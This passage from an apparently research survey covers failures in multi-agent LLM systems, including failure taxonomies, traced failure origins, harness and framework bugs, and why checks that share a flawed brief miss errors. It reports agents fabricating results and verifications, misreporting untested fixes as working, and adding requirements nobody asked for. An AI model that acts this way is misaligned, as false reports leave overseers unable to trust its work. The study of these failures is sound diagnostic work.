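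The framework matters too. When both used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer system design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues also raised ChatDev's success rate by redesigning it without changing the model. The label "system design" is therefore best read as a claim that a better design could have prevented the failure, not as a finding that the first fault was in the design.

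Successful runs also receive these labels. In a small comparison, o1 marked disobedience to the task specification in 33 percent of MetaGPT's successful runs and 17 percent of its failed ones. Some failure modes, such as not recognizing when to stop, appeared only in failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports at least one error in 91.2 percent of 500 debates that reached the right answer. How often a fault is labeled therefore does not show how often it causes failure.

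### Following 95 failures back to their origin

Wang and colleagues wanted to know where each failure began. They took 88 of their 95 runs from Who&When, the collection of failed runs that Shen and colleagues used to test their monitor, and the other seven from the human-labelled part of the MAST traces. Who&When covers two systems:

- **Magentic-One** is a team that its developers put together by hand. An orchestrator directs four agents that browse the web, read files, write code and use a terminal.
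- **CaptainAgent** has a manager agent that assembles a new group of expert agents for each question.

A separate instance of Claude read each trace in full and filled in a 38-field form. It had to identify the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure and cite the exact step for every event it recorded.

Most faults in the Who&When runs entered early. The median fault entered 18 percent of the way through its run, and the median distance from the fault to the failing output was 67 percent of the run. Many runs were short, so the median distance in steps was only 5.5, but the longest distance was 126 steps.

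Human annotators for Who&When had marked a decisive step in each run, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the origin at that same step in 40 of the 88 runs. In 37 runs, the origin came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agents acted on it at the decisive step. In the other 11, the origin came later, mostly because the agents had fixed the error the annotators had marked and then failed because of a different one.

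| Kind of origin | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 40 | An agent had adequate information and chose badly |
| Fabrication | 25 | An agent stated a fact, a result or a check that it had never obtained |
| Lost observation | 10 | An agent misread or dropped something in its input |
| Coordination | 8 | A handover between agents went wrong |
| Interface | 7 | A tool or its connection was faulty |
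| Specification | 4 | The brief was defective from the start, and the agent could not have known |
| Environment | 1 | An outside system was faulty |

The fabrications include made-up search results and placeholders. One agent passed the text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool in place of a real key, and the tool reported success.

In 71 runs, the fault first corrupted what the agents believed about the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or an impression of what a web page showed. These beliefs spread easily. Typically, one agent formed the belief and sent it to another, which acted on it.

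Thirteen runs went wrong at admission, the stage where a system takes on the task and sets its goal and limits. In ten of them, CaptainAgent's manager gave its group a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents never received the real question. These runs are the closest in the data to the case of the planner who misread the accountant's note.

How often a failure starts this way depends on the system. Twenty percent of the CaptainAgent runs went wrong at admission, compared with none of the Magentic-One runs. The failure began with fabrication in 39 percent of CaptainAgent runs and 7 percent of Magentic-One runs. The figures in the table therefore depend on the mix of systems.

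Wang and colleagues did not have people annotate the runs that Claude annotated, so they cannot report how often a person would have agreed with it. They expect that a human check would change some of the labels for kind of origin, which were the hardest part of the form to fill in. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure.

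### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), Wang and colleagues found that the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 runs, that evidence was already there when the fault entered.

Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 41 others, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. These 60 runs make up 88 percent of those in which evidence existed. In one of the 19, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

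An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31 percent). The agent that had made the error or its orchestrator raised the flag in 17 of these runs, and another agent did so in only three. Magentic-One had flags in more of its runs than CaptainAgent (41 percent vs. 25 percent) because Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a ledger of the team's progress and notes when the team is stuck in a loop.

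In another 14 runs, an agent only voiced doubt, and no agent acted on it. Agents responded in 34 runs, including some where no agent had flagged a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the agents tried a different action but still held the same mistaken belief, and they were soon repeating steps without progress again.

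The zero is weaker evidence against self-correction than it looks, because Who&When contains only failed runs. A run whose faults the agents had all repaired would probably have succeeded and been left out. The protocol also defines the origin as a fault whose consequences reached the failure, which almost rules out a fault that the agents had fully repaired. The runs where Claude placed the origin after the step that humans marked as decisive show that agents did repair some errors. The result still shows how correction failed in the runs where it was not enough.

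The traces come from collections published in 2025, so they record older models. Newer agents may make fewer of these errors, but they still fail to use evidence they have. In the FeatureArc experiments, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, agents often violated requirements in the specifications they had received.

### Which controls could have reached the fault

Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but not in the 56 where the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared state that restoring one agent does not cover.

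For each run, Claude also listed every type of control that would have detected the fault and could have acted on the affected part of the system, then picked the most direct one.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract that fixes the goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
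| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rules for stalled runs and for stopping | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules that block certain actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| An enforced protocol for coordination | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separation of instructions from outside data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
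| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The independent judge comes first because so many traces contained evidence that the agents had ignored. Recording sources was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly in runs that began with a fabrication. In those runs, a rule against storing any claim without a source would have rejected the made-up fact before another agent could use it.

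Checkpoints reached the fault in only one run, even though restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. This is probably because a checkpoint cannot detect faults, so it cannot reach one by itself. The judge can detect a fault, but another part of the system has to repair it.

These counts are Claude's judgements about what each control could have done. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with any of the controls added, and a judge with access to evidence may not use it. The code reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta tested could write and run their own tests, yet their verdicts were right only slightly more often than guesses. So 74 percent is closer to an upper limit on what a judge would catch than to an estimate.

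Similarly, a task contract would have helped the CaptainAgent groups only if it had recorded the user's question rather than the manager's garbled version.

### Why 44 percent and 4 percent can both be right

Part of the difference comes from what the two studies count. MAST labels each symptom in a run, while Wang and colleagues assign each run one primary origin, so MAST's shares of labels cannot be compared directly with their shares of runs. When Wang and colleagues applied MAST's labels to their own 95 runs, they averaged 2.9 labels per run.

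The labels and the origins also describe different moments. Wang and colleagues could compare the two within the same runs, and they found that each common label covered several kinds of origin:

| MAST label | MAST category | Runs | Most common origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | System design | 49 | 23 wrong decisions, 15 fabrications, 5 coordination faults |
| Incorrect verification | Verification | 44 | 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 coordination faults |
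| Drifting from the task | Misalignment between agents | 15 | 6 coordination faults, 3 defective briefs, 3 wrong decisions |

Most runs that disobeyed the specification went wrong because an agent made a bad choice or invented a fact, not because the specification was faulty. But in nine of the 15 runs that drifted from the task, the fault entered at admission, when the task was handed over. Some of the clearest design-phase faults therefore fall outside MAST's system-design category.

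A trace from HyperAgent, a framework for repairing software, shows how the same events look under each method. The task was to fix a slider that blocked the user's clicks in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The executor agent wrote a test script that opened a window and needed a person to operate it, so the only output was an unrelated message about fonts. The executor still told the planner that the fix worked, and ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planner declared the fix tested and ended the task.

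Cemri and colleagues labelled the failures in this trace as disobeying a role and withholding information, partly because another agent had not shared a possible solution. Wang and colleagues place the origin at the step where the planner read the report and dropped the remark that the output was only an example. They suggest that the planner should accept a claim that a fix is "tested" only if a record of the test run is attached, and that it should read the record itself. The labels alone would not have been enough to identify this repair.

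The 4 percent figure is too narrow a measure of design errors because it covers only briefs that arrived with defects the agent could not have recognized. It leaves out most of the CaptainAgent runs where the manager garbled the task, even though the experts in those runs worked from a bad brief. All 13 admission faults together account for 14 percent of the runs.

In 56 runs (59 percent), the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule. This still broader count comes closest to design error as defined here, but it is probably too broad because it includes plans that an agent wrote for itself a few steps earlier, which no other agent had to take as given.

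A wrong decision by one agent counts as a fault in execution, but a different workflow might have stopped it from spreading. So even if we knew exactly where every fault began, we would not know how many failures a better design could prevent.

### Faults in the software around the agents

Wang and colleagues found the content-filter crash mentioned earlier by accident. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When (45 percent), the filter rejected the orchestrator's call to update its progress ledger, which ended the orchestrator's loop. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer of its own. None of the 126 CaptainAgent runs ended this way. These counts come from a text search of the raw traces, so they do not depend on Claude's annotations.

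The human labels in Who&When don't show the crash. In 21 of the 25 runs with a made-up final answer, the annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web surfer. A method for finding the responsible agent could therefore score well on this benchmark by attributing the harness's answer to an agent.

In the traces that Claude annotated, most failures began with a fault before the crash, so the crash may not be why these runs failed to reach a right answer. A harness fault appears as a second, independent cause in eight runs. Without the crash, the orchestrator would at least have had more steps to notice the earlier fault.

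Faults of this kind are more prominent in developers' reports than in benchmark traces. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 descriptions of failures from issues and code changes in 229 GitHub projects. They attributed 47.5 percent of the failures to causes outside the agent's behavior. The most common type, at 26.3 percent, was a failure of an external tool or programming interface. By their mapping, 63 percent of the failures belong to types that are not in MAST.

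This share of nearly half may overstate how often the surrounding software causes agent failures. Developers tend to open an issue when something visibly breaks, and they may never report a poor plan that causes no visible error. Planning failures made up 8.1 percent of the failures that Li and colleagues took from research papers, but 0.7 percent of those from GitHub. The category "outside the agent" also includes outages of services that no framework developer controls.

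### Bugs in agent frameworks

Many developers build agents on a shared framework, so one bug in it can affect many systems. Long, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *LOGICHUNTER*, searched for such bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three widely used frameworks. Their method has two stages:

1. A set of agents studies the framework's documentation, its definitions of valid input and examples from real projects. It then writes tests with inputs that are valid but unusual. Many tests contain a probe, which states what the result should be.
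2. When a test fails, another agent investigates. It can read the documentation and source code and run further experiments before it decides whether the framework or the test is wrong.

The method found 40 previously unknown bugs. The frameworks' developers confirmed 30 of them and had fixed 26 by the time of the study. Only eight raised an unexpected error. The other 32 were silent, meaning the code ran to the end but did the wrong thing. Some, for example, turned an empty value into a missing one.

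| Part of the framework | Bugs | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to models and outside services | 14 | Failed calls, broken conversion of responses |
| Workflow and callbacks | 8 | Interrupted progress, inconsistent records of events |
| Memory, retrieval and storage | 8 | Polluted context, wrong ranking or source |
| Data formats and configuration | 6 | Fields that disappear without warning |
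| Tool calls and output parsing | 4 | Missing calls, corrupted arguments |

Xue and colleagues, as summarized by Long and colleagues, found that bugs in agent frameworks have the same root causes as bugs in other software, such as faulty logic, incompatible versions and mishandled errors. Xue and colleagues also reported that these bugs can pass into the applications built on a framework, causing wrong results, lost context and crashes.

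Neither finding shows how often framework bugs spoil real runs. Long and colleagues deliberately looked for unusual inputs and tested versions from 2025. But their results show that a framework can pass its own tests and still alter what an agent reads or does.

### Why an agent may receive no sign of the fault

Because the harness builds an agent's context, a fault in the harness can change or remove the information that would reveal it. In the Magentic-One crash, the orchestrator got no further turn to respond. With a silent bug in memory or parsing, the agent gets another turn, but its context looks normal and gives no sign that information is missing.

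*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers a personal assistant that Wu runs, which connects several language models to WhatsApp and Discord and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that lasted from 13 hours to 60 days while every automatic indicator stayed green.

In one case, a function looked for a configuration file in three places, but the file was somewhere else on the live system. When the function didn't find it, it switched to a mode without filtering and ran that way for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. The unit tests passed because their file setup relied on the same wrong assumption as the code.

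A model can also treat an error message as ordinary content. In Wu's system, a logging bug saved an error page in the store that supplied material for a model's news digests. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it out as a routine update. Four of the 22 incidents were of this type. The model used its context as it usually does, so if it had been prompted to review the digest against that context, it would have found the crisis well supported.

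The checks can also be broken. Wu discovered that 67 of the system's automatic checks had been running empty commands for months, so they could not have failed, whatever state the system was in.

People discovered about 70 percent of the failures by noticing something odd in the assistant's output. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks caught almost none of them first. When Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents, the further checks had prevented none, though the rules added afterwards could block 87 percent from happening again.

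These figures cover only failures that one system's ordinary alarms had missed, so they do not show how well tests work in general. Wu and Claude, which had helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators. The count excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Even when a framework fault produces a visible symptom, the agent may misread it. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented an argument, the service may be down, or the tool may have returned a malformed reply that the agent did not check. The agent sees a failed call in all three cases, but rewriting the call would be the right repair only in the first.

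Long and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agent's ability to identify framework bugs depends on how much it can see. Of 1,000 failed tests, 28 exposed real framework bugs and the rest had other causes. The investigating agent identified 20 of the 28 bugs with all its tools, but 10 when it could see only the test and its result. An agent in the middle of a task often has a similarly limited view, because it sees the failed call but has not read the framework's source code.

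Agents notice plausible wrong values less often than error messages. Wang and colleagues summarize an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91 percent of trials but a believable wrong value in only 59 percent. They also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, who planted faults in the messages between agents over 29,000 runs. In 21 percent of the failures, nothing signalled a problem at the time.

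In Zhou and colleagues' runs, only about 3 percent of tasks still succeeded after a message fault when agents worked in a chain or a hierarchy. In a flat layout, 53 percent did, because the correct information could still arrive by another route.

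## Why correction loops miss faults in what they work from

If a checker judges work against the same brief the work was based on, it will approve work that repeats the brief's errors. To expose those errors, it needs correct information from another source, which was available in Zhou and colleagues' flat teams.

### The shared-reference argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

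1. A check compares the work with a reference.
2. In many agent systems, the reference comes from the same brief or design as the work.
3. If that brief or design is wrong, work that follows it correctly will match the reference.
4. Better checking of the work therefore does not, by itself, expose the fault.

In the shop example, all twelve files passed because the tester took its expected totals from the planner's mistaken brief, which grouped orders by order date. If the owner pays for a better tester that makes up a thousand files and never miscalculates a total, it will find every slip in the coder's loop. But working from the same brief, it will still approve a program that puts orders in the wrong month, and the owner will have more reason to trust the result.

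A check needs a reference almost by definition, but the reference can be unwritten. For example, almost any program is expected not to crash, whatever its brief contains. Unwritten standards like this one can reveal a design fault by accident.

The work and the reference it is checked against may share a source, depending on how developers build the system. In Anthropic's application builder, the generator and the evaluator shared one product specification. In other systems, the tester works from the user's original request, so a planner's misreading can't affect the tests, though a mistake in the request still can.

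If a brief is ambiguous, the coder and the tester may read it differently, and the failed test will show that something is unclear. A brief that is clear but wrong gives no such signal, because both will read it the same way. If it says "group the orders by order date" when it should name a different date, the coder and the tester will both use the order date, and the test won't reveal the mistake.

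### A calculation with twenty steps

A simple model shows how much a wrong brief can cost. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, an agent makes an error in each step with probability *e*, and the system corrects a share *c* of these errors. The brief is wrong with probability *b*, and the system catches and repairs a share *d* of the wrong briefs before work starts. If all these events are independent and any remaining error ruins the task, the probability of success is

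*P* = [1 − *b*(1 − *d*)] × [1 − *e*(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

The table uses 20 steps, an error rate of 5 percent per step and a brief that is wrong 20 percent of the time.

| Step errors corrected | Wrong briefs repaired | Runs that succeed | Failed runs that had a wrong brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29% | 28% |
| 80% | 0% | 65% | 58% |
| 90% | 0% | 72% | 72% |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 80% | 50% | 74% | 38% |

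Correcting 80 percent of the step errors raises the success rate from 29 to 65 percent, so ordinary correction is still worthwhile. But even correcting every step error would raise it only to 80 percent. As the steps improve, wrong briefs account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Once the system corrects 80 percent of step errors, repairing half of the wrong briefs raises the success rate to 74 percent, slightly more than the 72 percent achieved by halving the remaining step errors.

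This ranking depends on the assumed numbers. If only 5 percent of briefs were wrong, the system would start at 78 percent. Repairing half of the wrong briefs would raise that to 80 percent, and halving the remaining step errors would raise it to 86 percent. Between 14 and 59 percent of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced began with a design error, depending on how broadly one counts. The model also leaves out the harm done when a revision spoils a correct step.

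### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Sometimes the reference that a loop checks work against comes from the work itself. Developers often ask a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this order affects the tests.

Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in three Python benchmarks. For each task, the study used at most one faulty program, the one that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, and excluded any that failed more than half. The remaining faults were therefore fairly hard to find. The models then wrote tests in several set-ups. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program but passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

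Tests detected 25 percent of the faults when a model wrote them from the task description alone, in a fresh conversation, but about 14 percent when the faulty program was already in the conversation as the model's own answer. The drop ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points and was significant for all five models.

Tests that models wrote from both the task description and the program detected only about 2 points more faults than tests they wrote from the program alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. Once a program is in the context, models seem to take most of the expected results in their tests from it.

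Asking the models for more care did not help either. In one set-up, they had to reason step by step before writing the tests, and in another they had to question their first tests and revise them. Both methods produced more tests than working from the description alone, but their fault detection rates were about 13 percentage points lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set found more faults.

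The likely reason is that the expected results were wrong. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the other tests did, but they flagged it as faulty more frequently. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected results directly, so this is an inference. It is consistent with FeatureArc, where agents wrote and tested their code in one session and their own tests gave little warning of errors.

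Keeping the program out of the context removes one source of shared error, but even the tests written in a fresh conversation missed three quarters of these faults.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

A system can go further and give the work to separate authors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, all versions run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

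*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. All worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a separate reference program.

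Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right output on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half the faults occurred in more than one program, and the programmer with the most experience with similar systems made several of the shared mistakes.

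One of these mistakes was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, the angle is 0 degrees when that point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is between the other two. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

Later papers sometimes blame the specification for the joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), for example, attributes them partly to shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications. Knight and Leveson rejected this explanation and blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. The programmers could also email questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw,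 every programmer received the answer. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that programmers working separately make some of the same mistakes even when their specification is sound. It did not test a wrong specification, but the result can be inferred from its design. A program failed if its output differed from that of the reference program. If the specification had contained a wrong rule, and all the programmers and whoever wrote the reference program had followed it, the million tests would not have revealed the mistake. Knight and Leveson write that the versions can avoid a shared design fault only if there are multiple, independent specifications.

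In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

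Using different programming languages did not always prevent shared mistakes. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

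Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. This suggests that voting removed the mistakes of individual programs but left the common one in place, much as agreement among LLM judges can hide an error they all share.

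In the repeat, disagreement between programs also revealed an ambiguity in the specification, which leaves open how to measure certain angles. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and gave different answers in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues counted these cases as failures, but in a working system they would be a reason to recheck the specification.

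### How faults pass from requirements into code

Software teams often write several documents to get from a request to a program, and some agent systems do the same. With each document, the agents can catch a mistake, but they can also add one that later agents assume is correct.

Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, compared such a process with a single prompt. The task was to write a Python class, a unit of code that groups related functions and data. In the full process, four agents worked in sequence:

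1. A requirements engineer turned the task description into a requirements document.
2. An architect turned that document into a design.
3. A developer wrote the code from the design.
4. A tester wrote tests from the original task description, and the developer had up to three rounds to fix the code.

Each stage had a correction loop in which two of the other agents commented on the result and its author revised it. The table shows how many of 100 classes passed all of the benchmark's tests.

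| Model | Single prompt | Full process | Process without design | Process without testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46 | 32 | 31 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21 | 22 | 29 | 17 |

Two of the three models did much worse with the full process. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained one class, but its baseline was unusually low. With a single prompt, 49 of its failures came from a missing class, compared with 2 in the full process. Avoiding these failures should have produced a large gain, so the process probably introduced other errors that offset most of it.

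The researchers inspected the failed programs by hand and found that those from the full process had more requirements that nobody had asked for. Overly strict input checks caused no failures with the single prompt, but with the full process they caused 9 for GPT-4o-mini and 6 for each of the other models. Violations of explicit instructions also rose from 2 to 12 for GPT-4o-mini. This is consistent with agents adding or changing requirements along the way and the developer faithfully implementing them. But Shafin and colleagues did not trace each added check to the document where it first appeared, so the developer may have invented some of them.

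The testing stage is the most relevant part of this experiment because the tester worked from the task description, not the design. Removing it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 13 classes and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 5, but raised GPT-4o-mini's by one. Testing against something other than the design therefore seems to help, though DeepSeek-V3 still scored lower with the testing stage than it did with a single prompt. The models are old, and each had only one attempt per task, so differences of a few classes mean little.

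A request can also cause errors by leaving things out. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 72 people one of two Python tasks to complete with GPT-4o. One task was to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", which the description did not define. One third started right away. Another third first filled in a short template with goals, inputs and constraints, and the rest first filled in a longer one that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behavior, edge cases and ways to choose between valid results.

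All participants wrote their own tests and confirmed that their code passed them. On average, the code then failed the following number of 33 hidden tests:

| Specification before coding | Hidden tests failed | Failures on tests of rules that must always hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 93% |
| Short template | 19.7 | 85% |
| Long template | 11.4 | 31% |

When participants wrote no specification, code that passed their own tests failed about two thirds of the hidden tests. These participants overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated theirs by about 22 points.

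The templates added no facts about the task, but people using them had to decide questions that GPT-4o would otherwise have settled without their knowledge. The size of the benefit is unclear. A simple comparison of the three groups found a highly significant difference, but the long template's advantage was no longer significant after an adjusted analysis and a correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.205). Some hidden tests also covered plausible rules that the task description never mentioned, so participants partly had to guess what the researchers had in mind.

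Finished code can act like a brief, because later work has to build on it. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the histories of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each with a specification that people had checked. Agents started every milestone from correct code in one condition and from their own earlier work in the other.

Each agent's score combines how many required features work with how much existing behavior the agent preserved. Agents scored over 80 percent when they started from correct code, but the best of them reached only 38 percent when they built on their own code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93 to 21 percent. Agents kept completing new features throughout a project, but their scores leveled off because they broke existing behavior faster than they repaired it. A growing share of the failures in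 later milestones came from earlier ones.

The faults in this experiment did not come from wrong requirements. A second model examined where the errors began for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the best combination of a model and its maker's own agent software. It attributed about 57 percent of the events in these chains of errors to faulty logic, meaning the agent aimed at the right behavior but implemented it badly. Deng and colleagues therefore provide evidence of how errors spread, as FeatureArc does, but not of how agents handle a bad specification. If agents handle errors in their own code this badly when the specification is right, they are unlikely to do better when the specification agrees with the error.

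### Proof checkers as the limiting case

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that takes a precise mathematical statement and a proof of it and checks whether every step follows from the rules. It is about as reliable as a check can be. An agent that uses one to correct its proofs gets exact feedback and, when it succeeds, a proof that needs no further review. But the checker only verifies that the proof establishes the statement, not that the statement is the one its author intended.

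Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works and states the goal as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this goal, and a proof checker will rightly accept the proof, because the goal doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

In the shop example, the coder could prove that its program computes the correct total by order date for every possible file. The proof would be stronger than any number of tests, but the owner would still get the wrong table. In the calculation above, a proof checker could raise the share of corrected step errors to 100 percent but would leave the success rate at 80 percent.

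Agents may also write the formal statements, and they can make mistakes there too. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in computer network design. Their system, Kepler, describes software and hardware with formal rules and uses a solver to search for a combination that satisfies every rule. To test whether a model could write such rules, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe 11 software systems and compared its rules with an expert's.

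Of the 45 rules the model wrote, 11 matched the expert's, 14 were correct additions and 20 were wrong. It also missed 22 of the expert's rules. But its descriptions of five hardware systems were almost perfect, probably because the facts are in data sheets. The model had to cite a source for every claim, but the sources for the wrong rules were poor or incomplete.

One rule wrongly limited a certain tool for scaling applications to the platform Kubernetes, when the tool also works with Knative, which the prompt had mentioned. A solver using this rule would never suggest a design with Knative, and no check of its reasoning would reveal why. Sahu and colleagues therefore have experts review the rules before the solver uses them.

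### How an agent might notice anyway

Agents may still find a fault in their brief by inferring what the user meant, asking for clarification, or coming across facts that contradict it.

A model can also use what it learned from similar tasks in training as a reference. Konstantinou and colleagues found some evidence that models do this. For one benchmark, they had models write tests from task descriptions that an earlier study had weakened, for example by making the wording vaguer. These tests still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description together with the faulty program. For some models, the weakened descriptions worked better than the originals.

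But a weakened description leaves something out, whereas a wrong brief states something false. Inference also works best when the user wants what most people want. The accountant's rule is specific to this shop, and a model that relies on what is typical may well use order dates instead of shipping dates. An agent that tries to infer unstated requirements can also invent some, as the overly strict checks in the experiment by Shafin and colleagues show.

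Asking is more reliable if someone who knows the answer is available. It worked in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where programmers could write in with questions and the answers went to everyone. An agent needs a similar channel in its harness and a reason to use it. A clear and plausible mistake in the brief, unlike an ambiguity, gives the agent nothing to ask about.

Facts from outside can expose a fault that no agent suspected. Madduru (2026), in *When Agents Implement Systems*, describes how a Claude agent built a data system with a database, a search index and a display that draws the data as a network. The agent introduced five system-level defects and later fixed them:

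| Defect | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The program looked for its settings in a place that depended on where it started | An error message, but only for one way of starting it |
| Repeating a storage operation created duplicates | A test that ran the operation twice, added later |
| The database returned links to items that were missing from its answer | The display crashed |
| Processing became very slow for larger inputs | The user noticed the delay |
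| Labels filled the screen at some zoom levels | An automatic comparison of screenshots |

The missing items show that a whole system can reveal faults that a local test overlooks. The existing tests checked that the database returned the right links, and it did. But the software that drew the network required an item at both ends of every link. Its developers had written it separately from this project, so it served as an independent reference, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

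All five defects were mistakes in carrying out a detailed specification that people had written beforehand, so the case does not show that an agent can find a fault in the specification itself. The closest example is a flaw in the agent's own design for the display, which the specification had left open. The display loaded and redrew everything after each click. Each operation was correct on its own, and only a person who tried the system noticed the problem.

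The case also shows that an agent can respond to a real problem without verifying its fix. The complaint about speed concerned a document that took 242 seconds to process. The agent made the program handle several parts at once, tested it on a smaller document and reported that the fix worked, but it never timed the original document again.

### What detection requires

To detect a design error by checking, an agent system needs a reference independent of the design and an agent that reads it and can act on a mismatch.

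A second specification is not necessarily independent of the first. Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments that used more than one specification. Kelly and Avižienis used three, each in a different language, but one person wrote them all, so they could share that person's misunderstandings. Ramamoorthy and colleagues used two independently written specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the program, which exposed faults in the specifications while they were still easy to repair. An agent that merely rewrites the planner's brief in its own words is closer to the first case.

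Whether a source is independent also depends on the fault. The accountant's note is independent of the planner's misreading, so it could expose the wrong brief. If the accountant had made a mistake in the note, the system would need another source to catch it, such as the shop's books from last year.

The reference helps only if an agent compares it with the design. In most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. A tester that has last year's books but is told to check the program against the brief may never open the books.

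Finally, the agent that finds the mismatch needs a way to get the design changed. Suppose the tester notices that the January total differs from the books, but can only send its report to the coder. The coder will compare the program with the brief, see that they agree, and perhaps conclude that the test is wrong. The report has to reach the planner, who can correct the brief, or the accountant, who can decide whether the brief or the books are right.

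## Repairing the design before and between runs

An agent system can check the brief before the coder starts. Otherwise, by the time a tester notices a wrong January total, the coder has already built the wrong program. If the same kind of fault keeps returning, the developers or another agent can change the system itself between runs.

### Checking the brief before work starts

The checks below all use a source other than the planner's brief, so any of them could expose its wrong date rule.

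| Check | What it compares | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The finished work with conditions fixed before planning | The owner supplies last January's orders and the total from the books, which the program must reproduce |
| Clarifying question | The planner's reading with an answer from someone who knows | "An order from 30 January ships on 2 February. Which month does it count in?" |
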